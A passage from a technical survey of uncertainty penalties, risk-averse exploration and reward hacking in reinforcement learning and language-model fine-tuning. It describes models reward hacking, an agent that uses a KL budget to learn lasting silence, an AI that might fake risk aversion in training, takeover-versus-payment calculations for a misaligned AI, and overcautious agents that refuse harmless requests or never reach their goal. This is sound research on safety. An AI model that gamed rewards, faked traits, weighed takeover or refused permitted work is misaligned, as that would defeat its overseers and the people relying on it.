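Subtracting the variance of the ensemble delayed the decline but didn't raise the best win rate above that of a single reward model. The overlap penalty delayed the decline and also raised the best win rate. Without a penalty, the new reward model did about as well as a standard one, so most of the gain seems to come from the penalty. At κ = 50, the language model failed to learn a stable strategy. Sun and colleagues also show examples in which the model trained with the standard score refused harmless requests, while the one trained with the penalty answered them.

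However, the overlap measure penalises an answer too little when the reward model overrates it and σ is small. An answer with an unusually high score overlaps with few others, so its u is low unless σ is large. The method also doesn't apply directly to reward models that compare two answers at once or that write out their judgements.

### Disagreement among annotators

People may also disagree about the reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines their disagreement with that of an ensemble of value functions. The motivation comes from human feedback for language models, but the tests use grid worlds and simulated robots. The agent scores each action by

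μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is the average of five value estimates, σ_m is their standard deviation, and σ_h is the standard deviation among three annotators' ratings. In the main tests λ was 2, and α and β were both 0.5.

Dividing by the uncertainty keeps positive values positive, whereas subtracting it can make them negative. But when values are negative, division favours uncertainty. If two actions are both worth −10 and their denominators are 1 and 2, they score −10 and −5, so the agent chooses the more uncertain one. Its choice again depends on where the designer puts zero.

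The grid worlds contain traps that give a reward of 4 although the designer wants the agent to avoid them. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, a standard algorithm entered traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes of training and the new method 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. (Another table in the paper, for the same grid and period, gives 141 and 10.) On a smaller grid, Singha tested the parts separately:

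| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Both uncertainties estimated but not used to reduce the value | 13.5 |
| Value reduced for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Value reduced for ensemble disagreement only | 4 |
| Value reduced for both | 0 |

The annotators were simulated in a way that favours the method. Each one reported the true reward plus random noise. The third annotator's noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so the three disagreed about three times as much at traps as at other squares. In effect, the designer had marked the traps in advance, much as with a state penalty. Real annotators might disagree most about harmless matters of taste, and they might all agree that a trap is safe.

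It is also unclear how well the agent did its task. On the smaller grid, its true return settled at about −4.0, which is what an agent would get by wandering for all 40 steps, at −0.1 each, without reaching a trap or the goal. Its observed return was 9.1, which fits an agent that reaches the goal, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the −4.0 figure is right, the agent avoided the traps in the same way as the robot that stayed near its start.

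### Errors that every model shares

Singha added the annotators partly because an ensemble can agree on a wrong reward. Ensembles of reward models for language models have the same weakness. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when the members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar limit when several language models acted as judges. Late in training, the judges' combined reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

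Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement can't reveal such errors. Suppose each of J judges makes an error with two independent parts, one that all the judges share and one of its own. If the parts have variances S and V, then

variance of the average score's error = S + V/J

expected disagreement = V · (J − 1)/J

The shared part, S, doesn't appear in the second formula. If five judges have S = 4 and V = 1, their average has an error variance of 4.2 and their disagreement is 0.8. If they have S = 0 and V = 5, the error variance is 1 and the disagreement is 4. A penalty on disagreement would be five times as large for the second group, although its average is more accurate.

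If five reward models all give an answer 9, the answer may deserve 9, or it may deserve 6 and all five may overrate it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as a program that checks whether the answer is correct. Adding more reward models of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does changing the formula that combines their scores.

Afrin and Shihab also tested several ways of combining five judges on school mathematics problems. For each problem, the judges chose among 32 answers from a small language model. The plain average picked a correct answer for 12 of 120 problems, and the average with an uncertainty penalty for 13, a difference well within the margin of error. The small model seldom solved a problem, which left little room for any method to do better. The judges also only chose among finished answers, whereas a language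 model that trains against them has many more chances to find an error they all share.

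## How each penalty changes exploration

An agent that overrates a route takes it, earns less than expected and corrects its estimate, but an agent that underrates a route stays away and may never discover its mistake. It can correct the underestimate only by visiting places it knows poorly, and penalties affect which places it visits. Proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy usually assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which a cautious agent may not do.

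### The same uncertainty as a bonus or a penalty

Suppose the robot knows from long experience that one route is worth 5. It has never taken a second route, whose value it estimates at 4 with a standard deviation of 4. The return from a single trip also varies around the route's true value with a standard deviation of 4.

Trying the new route once lowers the robot's expected reward for that trip by 1. But the robot can then keep using the route if the trip goes well, or return to the old one if it goes badly. Having this information raises the expected reward of each later delivery by about 0.7, so the trip is worthwhile if at least two more deliveries follow.

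Exploration methods often encourage such trips with a bonus for uncertainty. The agent picks the action with the highest Q̄ + κσ instead of the highest Q̄ − κσ. The bonus and the penalty can use the same estimate σ, as they did for Luis and colleagues. At κ = 1, the new route scores 8 with the bonus and 0 with the penalty, while the known route scores 5.

The bonus follows a principle called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. If the new route turns out to be bad, the robot's estimate and the bonus both fall, and the robot stops using the route. This works only if the robot survives the bad trips. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the usual assumptions about exploration may be reasonable in virtual environments, where the agent can always restart, but not for expensive robots or robots that work near people.

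### A route the robot never tries

Now suppose the robot estimates the new route at 8, still with a standard deviation of 4. If its belief follows a normal distribution, the new route has a 77% chance of being better than the known one. An agent that maximises expected return would take the new route. With a decision penalty at κ = 1, however, the new route scores 8 − 4 = 4, so the robot takes the known route. The robot learns nothing about the new route from that trip, so the new route scores 4 again on every later delivery.

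A single trip could change this. If the robot took the new route once and earned 8, its estimate would stay at 8, but the standard deviation would fall to

1/√(1/4² + 1/4²) = 2.83

The score would rise to 5.17 and the robot would switch routes. But the robot's uncertainty keeps it off the new route, so it never collects the data that would reduce the uncertainty. This is *self-confirming avoidance*. If the new route is worth 8, the robot loses 3 on every delivery.

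The table shows how the new route's score would change if someone made the robot take it and the trips returned 8 on average. The last column assumes that the designer has labelled the new route hazardous and applies a penalty of 4 for using it.

| Trips on the new route | Bonus, κ = 1 | No penalty | Decision penalty, κ = 1 | State penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 10.8 | 8 | 5.2 | 4 |
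| 3 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 15 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

The robot switches to the new route only if the first trip earns more than 7.66, which by its own estimate happens about 52% of the time. If the trip earns 6, the estimate falls to 7 and the score is 4.17, so the robot goes back to the known route and learns nothing more, even though it still expects the new route to be better by 2.

With a larger penalty weight, the robot needs more evidence before it switches to the new route. At κ = 2, it needs seven trips with an average of 8. Below κ = 0.75, the penalty is too small to keep it off the new route. Records from another robot or advice from someone who knows the route could also reduce its uncertainty.

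### What a state penalty leaves open

Before the first trip, the state penalty and the decision penalty in the table have the same effect. But the state penalty never fades, so the robot always avoids the labelled route. If the new route had no label, a state penalty elsewhere in the building wouldn't affect it, and the robot would try it at once, even if the designer had missed a hazard there.

The agent also has to know where the labelled hazards are. If it has a map, it can plan around them, and CARL learned to recognise catastrophes in simulation. But an ordinary Q-learning agent discovers a penalty only when it receives one. Suppose the robot currently values the short route at 10, the learning rate is 0.1 and the penalty λ for falling into the pit is 100. A fall returns −120 in total, so the new value is

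0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−120) = −3

The robot then prefers the long route, which is worth 5. If pits appear on only 1% of deliveries, this is a mistake, because the short route is worth 8.7 even with the penalty included. After one unlucky fall early in training, the robot avoids the short route and so doesn't gather the experience that would correct its estimate, just as it would under a decision penalty. Q-learning agents usually escape this by occasionally taking a random action, but here each random crossing risks another fall.

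Learning from failures can also be slow. In one of Mitta and colleagues' tests, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge on a 20 × 20 grid, and each move has a 4% chance of going in a random direction. Entering an unsafe state ends the episode. Over 1,500 episodes, a Q-learning agent with a penalty entered unsafe states 990.5 times on average and crossed the bridge 414.6 times. It found a near-optimal policy in only about half the runs. Mitta and colleagues explain that it failed so often at first that it took many episodes to reach the bridge. More caution would have improved exploration in this environment, because an agent that avoids unsafe states gets more steps to learn from.

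### GuardedMaze: taking neither path

An agent can also explore too little because it is averse to risky outcomes, even without a penalty on its own uncertainty. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a grid world called GuardedMaze, where two paths lead to a goal worth 16. Each of the first 32 steps reduces the reward by 1, so the short path earns more. That path passes a spot where there may be a guard, and the agent can't see in advance whether there is one. Passing the spot incurs a safety cost of 2 without a guard and 20 with one. The long path always incurs a safety cost of 4.

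The cost limit is 5. With a guard present 10% of the time, the short path has an average cost of 3.8, so an agent that considers only the average can take it. But the short path has a cost of 20 in the worst 5% of episodes, so an agent that has to keep the average over those episodes within the limit should take the long path.

McCarthy and colleagues trained agents with WCSAC, an existing risk-averse algorithm that applies the Lagrangian method to the CVaR of the cost. Some learned to take neither path, so they avoided the safety costs but never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues think these agents overestimated the cost of the long path and then explored it too little to correct the estimate.

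ORAC collects training data with a separate policy that is optimistic about both reward and cost. For reward, the policy uses the mean of two value estimates plus a multiple of their standard deviation. For cost, it uses the mean of an ensemble minus a multiple of the standard deviation. It makes this subtraction at each quantile of the cost distribution before computing the CVaR, so it still considers the worst outcomes but uses optimistic estimates of their cost. ORAC is therefore averse to aleatoric uncertainty and optimistic about epistemic uncertainty.

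The exploration policy also adjusts the penalty weight to

max(0, λ − (c − Ĉ))

where c is the cost limit and Ĉ is the optimistic estimate of the worst-case cost. Suppose two models put the cost of the long path at 4 and 8. Their mean is 6, which exceeds the limit of 5. Subtracting two standard deviations gives 2, which is within it. If λ is 4, the weight during exploration falls to 4 − (5 − 2) = 1, and the agent has more reason to try the path. Once it has done so often enough, both models should predict the true cost of 4. ORAC also limits how far exploration can depart from the learned policy, and reduces that limit to zero over the course of training.

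With ten runs per setting, the share of agents that learned to take the long path was:

| Chance of a guard | Risk-neutral | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 30% | 80% |

The risk-neutral agents always took the short path. ORAC learned faster than WCSAC, but McCarthy and colleagues had to make the maze easier. In early experiments, agents got stuck in a corner on the way to the long path, so the researchers placed a small bonus there to encourage exploration.

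The two algorithms' results were much closer on larger tasks. In the next table, the cost limit is 10 for the navigation tasks and 720 for CityLearn, which simulates a building's energy use. The CityLearn agent has to keep the temperature comfortable through random power cuts. "Worst-case cost" is the CVaR for the fraction of episodes in the first column.

| Task | WCSAC reward | ORAC reward | WCSAC worst-case cost | ORAC worst-case cost |
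|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, worst 50% | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, worst 25% | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, worst 50% | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, worst 25% | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn, worst 5% | −1,418 | −1,299 | 700 | 703 |

The differences in reward on the navigation tasks are smaller than the variation between runs. In CityLearn, ORAC reduced the loss by about 8% and stayed within the limit. The strongest evidence for optimistic exploration therefore comes from GuardedMaze, which McCarthy and colleagues chose because it shows the problem clearly. ORAC also doesn't guarantee safety during training, because an agent that assumes the lowest plausible cost will sometimes underestimate the real cost and discover this only by incurring it.

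Changing how the agent explores without changing its learned values is an older idea. *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Law, 2005), a master's thesis at McGill University, made exploration *more* cautious this way. The agent scored each action by a weighted sum of its ordinary value and its safety, and an action counted as less safe if its outcome was unpredictable or its immediate reward was low. In grid worlds with cliffs, moderate weights on safety worked best when the agent knew the risks in advance. With all the weight on safety, the agent wandered for tens of thousands of steps per episode, and about 70% of its episodes ended with a fall. Law acknowledges that an agent separated from its goal by a cliff would stay on the safe side and never reach the goal.

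### Caution that fades with data

If an agent's caution depends on its uncertainty, that caution should decrease as data accumulate. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how quickly this happens. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over models of the environment and values an action by its CVaR across those models. When the values follow a normal distribution, CVaR equals their mean minus κσ, where κ is about 0.80 when averaging over the worst half of the models and about 1.75 when averaging over the worst tenth.

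They prove that for a fixed policy, the gap between this cautious value and the true value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of transitions the agent has observed. Four times as much data halves the gap. But the proof assumes that observations of every action the policy uses increase in proportion to N, so it doesn't apply to an action the agent avoids. In the earlier example, averaging over the worst half of the models gives the new route a value of 4.8, so the robot stays on the known route however many deliveries it makes.

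An agent that always follows its cautious values explores too little, so Wang and Zhou add randomness through *posterior sampling*. The agent draws a few models at random from its distribution and estimates the CVaR from those, rather than computing it exactly. To estimate the average over the worst half, it draws two models and uses the lower value, and for the worst tenth, it draws ten and uses the lowest.

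The robot then takes the new route whenever every model it draws gives the route a value above 5. This happens on 60% of deliveries with two models and about 8% with ten. A more risk-averse robot explores less, but it will still try the route eventually. A disappointing trip reduces the chance of another without ruling it out. With a single model, the method becomes Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method that does not penalise risk.

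For problems in which each choice stands alone, Wang and Zhou also bound the *regret*, the total reward the agent loses by not always making the best choice. Measured by the agent's own cautious values, the regret after T choices grows no faster than about √T · ln T, so the average loss per choice approaches zero. The bound increases with risk aversion, roughly in proportion to the number of models drawn. They also prove that ordinary regret, measured by true expected reward, grows more slowly than T.

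### Learning with a limited view

Mitta and colleagues instead let the agent become less cautious by lowering the confidence it requires before it acts. In the bridge experiment, their agent can tell which states are unsafe only within two steps of its position. It doesn't know how reliably its actions work, so it keeps a count for each possible result of each action. These counts define a *Dirichlet distribution*, which gives an estimate of each transition probability and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty.

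From this, the agent calculates the probability ρ of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps if it takes the action now and then behaves as safely as it can. It also calculates the variance V of that estimate. It allows the action only if

ρ + √(V · C/(1 − C)) ≤ Φ

where Φ is the highest acceptable risk and C is the confidence the agent requires. An ordinary Q-learner then chooses among the allowed actions. If no action passes, the agent has to take the one with the lowest estimated risk. Like *SEVI*, the method is a filter, but the square root contains a decision penalty of κ = √(C/(1 − C)) times the standard deviation.

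The required confidence C falls as the agent revisits a state, and the weight κ on the standard deviation falls with it. κ is 3 at C = 0.9, 1 at C = 0.5, and 0 at C = 0. Suppose an action has an estimated risk of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the limit is 0.33. At C = 0.9, the estimated risk plus κ times the standard deviation is 0.5, so the action fails. At C = 0.5, the sum is 0.3, so the action passes.

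C depends on visits to the state, not on attempts at the action, so the agent can eventually try an action it has never taken there. If the delivery robot's κ fell in this way, the robot would try the new route once C dropped below 0.36. However, the filter allows an action whose estimated risk is itself above the limit only if no action passes.

The results on the slippery bridge depended heavily on what the agent believed at the start. Mitta and colleagues compared a prior with no information about the actions, a weak prior that moves usually go in the intended direction, and an accurate prior with the true probabilities. The averages over ten agents were:

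| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Entries into unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| None | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |

With no prior information, the stricter limit led to failure in 28% of episodes, compared with 11% for the looser limit. The agent couldn't tell which actions were safe, so near any unsafe state it judged every action too risky and chose one at random. If that action didn't bring it closer to danger, its estimated risk fell and the agent chose it on every later visit, without testing the others. In one run, the agent's first choice in a certain square was to stay put. After that, it left the square only when a random slip moved it, and it visited that square far more often than any other.

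The weak prior produced fewer failures than the accurate one at the same limit because it was too pessimistic. It set the chance of slipping into a neighbouring unsafe state at 6.25%, when the true figure was 1%, so the agent kept one square further away. But this pessimism could stop the agent from learning the task. When the agent could also move diagonally, the weak prior with a limit of 0.01 led to only 17.6 crossings in 500 episodes. Raising the limit to 0.33 increased crossings to 444.7 and failures from 14.5 to 38.9.

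Mitta and colleagues conclude that an agent with any guarantee of safety during learning may be unable to explore every state. The filter is meant to rule out actions that look too dangerous, but the best policy may include some of those actions.

### Timid and bold mice

*Risking your Tail* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) models data from an earlier experiment in which 26 mice explored a new object in a familiar arena. In the model, a mouse weighs an exploration bonus against the danger that a predator will detect it, which grows the longer it stays near the object. There was no predator, and 12 "brave" mice and 5 intermediate ones came to approach the object confidently. In the model, each safe visit lowered their estimate of the danger, including the danger of longer visits. The 9 "timid" mice never came to approach confidently. In the model, they start with higher estimates of danger that change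 slowly, so their exploration bonus runs out before their short visits provide enough evidence of safety. Shen and Dayan call this "self-censoring". The model also includes risk aversion, measured by CVaR, but the data couldn't separate this from pessimistic beliefs. Shen and Dayan point out that the two should differ once an animal has learned how dangerous the object is, because risk aversion would still affect its behaviour.

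## What the cautious agent does instead

A penalty lowers the scores of some actions, and the agent then takes whichever action scores highest, so its behaviour depends on the alternatives it has. Suppose the long route is closed and the robot can't look at the tile. Robot C, whose five models differ in their predictions about the pit, values the short route at 4 − 12κ. If its only alternative is to wait at the door for a reward of 0, it waits once κ exceeds 1/3, and the parcel doesn't arrive. If it can also call someone to carry the parcel across, and the call subtracts 3 from the usual 10, calling is worth 7. The robot then calls at any κ, and the parcel arrives with the same penalty and the same uncertainty.

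Waiting may also be worse than the robot estimates. Suppose porters push trolleys through the doorway, and a waiting robot causes a collision half the time, at a loss of 20. Waiting is then worth −10, less than crossing blind. But if the robot has only waited in empty corridors, its models will all value waiting at 0, so a decision penalty pushes it towards the doorway.

### When each fallback is unsafe

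A cautious agent favours standing still because it is familiar and its outcome looks predictable. This is suitable for a robot arm in a cage, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. Another action, such as braking gently, may have a better record, but that record only covers the conditions in which the agent has tried it. If the agent has never braked on ice, its record elsewhere does not show that gentle braking will work there.

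To do what a mentor would do, the agent has to predict the mentor, and its predictions are worst in unfamiliar situations, where it needs them most. Asking for help avoids the need to predict, but it takes up someone's time and may get no answer. The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits, which often means standing still.

### Finding the cautious action without a label

Designers usually choose the fallback themselves, as with the recovery action in *SEVI*. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) wanted the agent to discover it. In their first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Ten actions each name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh represents a request for help and always earns 0.25, but the agent sees only numbered actions. After training, the agent has to choose actions for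 pictures of clothing or letters, with no further rewards to learn from.

The agent trains an ensemble of networks to predict the reward for each action. To choose a policy for new images, it repeatedly draws N networks at random, finds the k networks under which its current policy does worst, and updates the policy to increase its average predicted reward under those k. With k = N, this maximises the average reward. With k = 1 and N = 20, it is close to planning for the worst case. In between, it approximates the CVaR for the worst fraction k/N of reward functions.

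The eleventh action earned 0.25 on every training image, so the networks tend to agree on its value even when they see a boot, but they don't agree on the values of the other ten. If three networks value calling the boot a "3" at 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.33, which is higher than 0.25, but the lowest value is 0, so an agent that goes by the lowest value would prefer the eleventh action.

With k = 1 and N = 20, the agent asked for help on 89% of clothing images and 68% of letters when it worked out a policy for each image separately. Policies that trusted a single network asked for help on only about 2% and 1%, respectively. The cautious agent rarely asked about familiar digits, and the letters it tried to classify were ones that resemble digits, such as *o*, *s* and *z*. When it had to find one policy for all the clothing images together, it asked for help on only 29% of them, because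 the worst network for the whole collection isn't the worst for every image.

In harder tasks, no action was safe everywhere. In one of them, naming digit a earned a + 1 if correct and −(a + 2)/9 if not, so guessing "9" could win 10 or lose 1.22, while guessing "0" could win 1 or lose 0.22. When shown clothing, the more cautious agents chose lower numbers. Another task restored the help action and added a signal that showed whether help was available. Asking for help earned 0.05 if it was available and lost 1.22 if it wasn't. The cautious agents asked often when help was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose low numbers instead.

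The last task was a driving game on a small grid. The car gained 1 for each space it moved forward and lost 2 for each space off the road. The penalty for hitting an obstacle was twice the car's speed. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and in the test they also appeared on it. The cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. But a stationary car can't lose anything in this game, because the collision penalty depends on the car's own speed, whereas in real traffic a stopped car can still be hit.

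This kind of caution also requires experience. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on 1% of the digits, planning for worse cases no longer made the agent ask for help more often. The networks had too little data to learn that asking for help always gave about the same reward. The networks can also share a mistake. If asking for help were harmful for images of clothing, they would probably still all predict a reward of 0.25. The method also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and is unsure only about the reward.

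### Asking too late

An agent that can call on a mentor still has to recognise when it needs one. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several signals for when to ask for help in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test, where the agent tended to jump over it and run on to the right-hand wall. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

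The mentor was a second agent, trained on the test levels, which supplied the next action whenever the first one asked. Trinh and colleagues didn't charge for requests, but compared the signals at equal rates of asking:

| Signal | The agent asks when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities (five versions, including entropy) | its policy looks unsure | Better than no help, worse than asking at random |
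| Anomaly detector on the image | the image looks unlike those in training | Barely better than action probabilities |
| Anomaly detector on the agent's internal features | those features look unlike those in training | Clearly better than action probabilities, about level with asking at random |

All the signals therefore brought the agent to the coin more often, but none clearly beat a rule that asks for help with a fixed probability at every step. The agents that relied on action probabilities asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin, because an agent that has learned to run right has little reason to hesitate before it reaches the wall. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so the mentor probably stepped in earlier.

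Trinh and colleagues showed that better timing was possible by training two further policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than every other method. The one that saw the image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the first agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was present (6.1% of steps against 13.4%), and mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that those features didn't represent the coin. In training, the agent could earn the reward just by running right, so it didn't need to represent the coin, and a measure of its own uncertainty can't detect an object that its features leave out.

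### A pessimist with a mentor

In 2020, Cohen and Hutter described an idealised agent that considers every model of the world it still finds plausible and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of them. Such an agent would explore little, so a mentor sometimes acts in its place. If the true environment is among the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an unprecedented event, and the designer doesn't have to list such events in advance. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and defers to it less and less.

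*RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design from 2022 that imitates the mentor instead of pursuing a reward. The agent ranks its models of the mentor by probability. It keeps a model if that model's probability is at least α times the combined probability of the model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help.

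Suppose the parcel robot can look at the tile again, the long route is open, and the robot has three models of what its mentor would do:

| | Probability of the model | Look first | Long route | Cross blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all three | | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Lowest of models 1 and 2 | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

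At α = 0.2, the robot drops model 3, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. It looks first on 50% of deliveries, takes the long route on 20% and asks for help on the remaining 30%, so it never crosses blind. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the models, so it crosses blind 13% of the time, even if model 1 is right and the mentor never would. At α = 0.05, the robot also keeps model 3. The lowest probability that the models give each action is then 0, so the robot always asks for help.

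The guarantee requires that one of the models be correct. If the agent gives the correct model a prior probability w, and α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never drops that model. While it keeps that model, the agent is no more likely than the mentor to take any given action, so it never does anything the mentor would never do. For example, if w = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.00001.

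The probability of asking for help also tends to zero, because the sum of its cubes over all time is finite. The decline may be slow, since a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition and still produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning commonly restrain them with a penalty for departing from a *base policy*, usually the model as it was before this training. The penalty measures neither the danger of a state nor the agent's uncertainty, but the *KL divergence* between the two policies:

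KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a)/b(a)]

Here π is the agent's policy and b is the base policy. The divergence is infinite if the agent ever takes an action that has zero probability under b.

The restraint can fail because the base policy is usually only a prediction of what trusted people would do. If model 1 in the table is the true mentor, a robot that always crosses blind is infinitely far from the mentor. But the Bayesian imitator, which averages over the models, gives crossing blind a probability of 0.13, so the robot's distance from the imitator is only log(1/0.13), or about 2.

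More data would soon rule out model 3 for ordinary deliveries, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem returns in new situations. Any model that fits the mentor's record has a twin that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, such as a delivery across a green floor, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. No record from before the event can distinguish the two. Their imitator gives simpler models a higher initial probability. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original's probability and keeps that ratio however much data the imitator gets before the event.

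Once the floor is green, the agent can behave like the twin for the rest of its lifetime. Its total penalty is at most about 14, because the imitator soon predicts the twin's behaviour and further steps add almost nothing to it. More data rules out only events that have already happened, and the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows extremely slowly. The argument matters when the agent is capable enough to find the highest-reward policy and that policy is dangerous.

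Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher and received more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation. With the larger budget, it learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back, so the agent kept receiving the neutral reward. The first few silences used much of the budget, after which staying silent used little more. Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the base model's teaching to this agent's in 89% of cases.

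With a budget of 10, the agent did the same, but less. That budget allows behaviour that the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly say nothing in even that share of real conversations, so the base model probably overestimates how likely this is. They stress that today's systems are too weak to show exactly the failure that the theorem describes. But the experiment shows that a small total budget can allow a lasting change in behaviour. Longer conversations with the same budget had at least as large a share of silences, although the average penalty per word was lower.

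Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the pessimistic one. As long as the pessimistic imitator keeps the correct model, its probabilities are never higher than the mentor's, so a policy within a given distance of it is at least as close to the mentor. The robot that always crosses blind would then face an infinite penalty. But nobody yet knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a realistic problem. Cohen and colleagues are also reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might leave out a possibility that matters.

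### Does the caution outlast the training?

Some agents, such as CARL and the planner of Radic Webster and Flach, calculate a penalty for each new plan whenever they act. They therefore still calculate it in unfamiliar places, though their estimates may be wrong there. By contrast, a policy trained on a penalised reward no longer receives the penalty once training ends, and keeps only the behaviour that scored well in training.

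The behaviour an agent learns from a state penalty need not be caution. Suppose every tile with a pit in training had yellow tape around it. A policy that avoids pits and a policy that avoids yellow tape would receive the same penalised reward, so training could produce either one. Similarly, the reward in the driving game included a state penalty for hitting obstacles, and the agents could learn to avoid them beside the road. When obstacles appeared on the road, the agents that didn't plan for bad cases still drove at full speed almost all the time. Nothing in training had required them to avoid obstacles there.

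### Risk aversion in resources

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, propose a trait that is supposed to hold well beyond training. They want developers to make AI systems risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. The target is neither a dangerous state nor uncertainty about a choice. It is an attitude to how much the AI ends up with, and they describe it with the exponential utility behind the entropic risk measure:

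u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. At α = 0.01, the AI prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

The purpose is to make it affordable to pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. Suppose an AI gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the world and ends up with nothing if it fails. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people would honour a promise to pay it x dollars. Utility can't exceed 1, so the attempt is worth at most 0.5, and the AI cooperates if

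0.51 · (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds for x of about $394. A risk-neutral AI would want more than half of everything. The method fails if the AI is more confident of taking over than of being paid, so it can't restrain one that is nearly certain to succeed. Too much risk aversion also does harm. With a much higher α, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

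Developers can train an AI only on small gambles, because they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world, so its risk aversion may not extend that far. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and also that an AI which already wanted vast resources might fake risk aversion in training. But they argue that risk aversion is easier to teach than most traits, because trainers can calculate the right answer to every gamble, the utility function is simple, and a loose preference for modest, reliable payments would be enough. Developers could also train on prizes below $1,000 and test on prizes of up to $100,000. This test would be informative, but the jump from $100,000 to world domination is far larger than the jump being tested.

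Changes in format can cause problems even at ordinary stakes. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) taught four language models this kind of risk aversion through a written description of their character. They compared these models with ones trained directly on menus of gambles, after changing how the choices appeared. On the two Qwen models, the best of twelve descriptions led to the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases, against 46–57% for direct training. On the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. When the models had to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, the directly trained ones often put all of it on the gamble. But character training made one of the Gemma models too cautious, and all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

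Risk attitudes can also change with the stakes in models not trained for this purpose. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium, the share of a gamble's average value that a model would give up for certainty. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, it rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at $10 million. Two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. The larger models changed in the direction that Thornley and MacAskill want, but fell far short of their example of α = 0.01, at which an even chance of $10 million or nothing is worth about $69.

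## Penalties when the true state is hidden

A state penalty depends on the state the agent enters, but in a partially observable environment the agent doesn't know which state that is. The robot at the door knows where the tile is but not whether there is a pit, to which it assigns a probability of 0.2. The designer therefore has to turn a penalty on states into a penalty on beliefs. There are several ways to do this, and some discourage the robot from looking before it crosses.

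### Averaging the hazard over the belief

The standard choice is to average, as with ordinary rewards. If h(s, a) is the hazard of taking action a in state s, the penalty under belief b is

λ · Σ b(s) · h(s, a)

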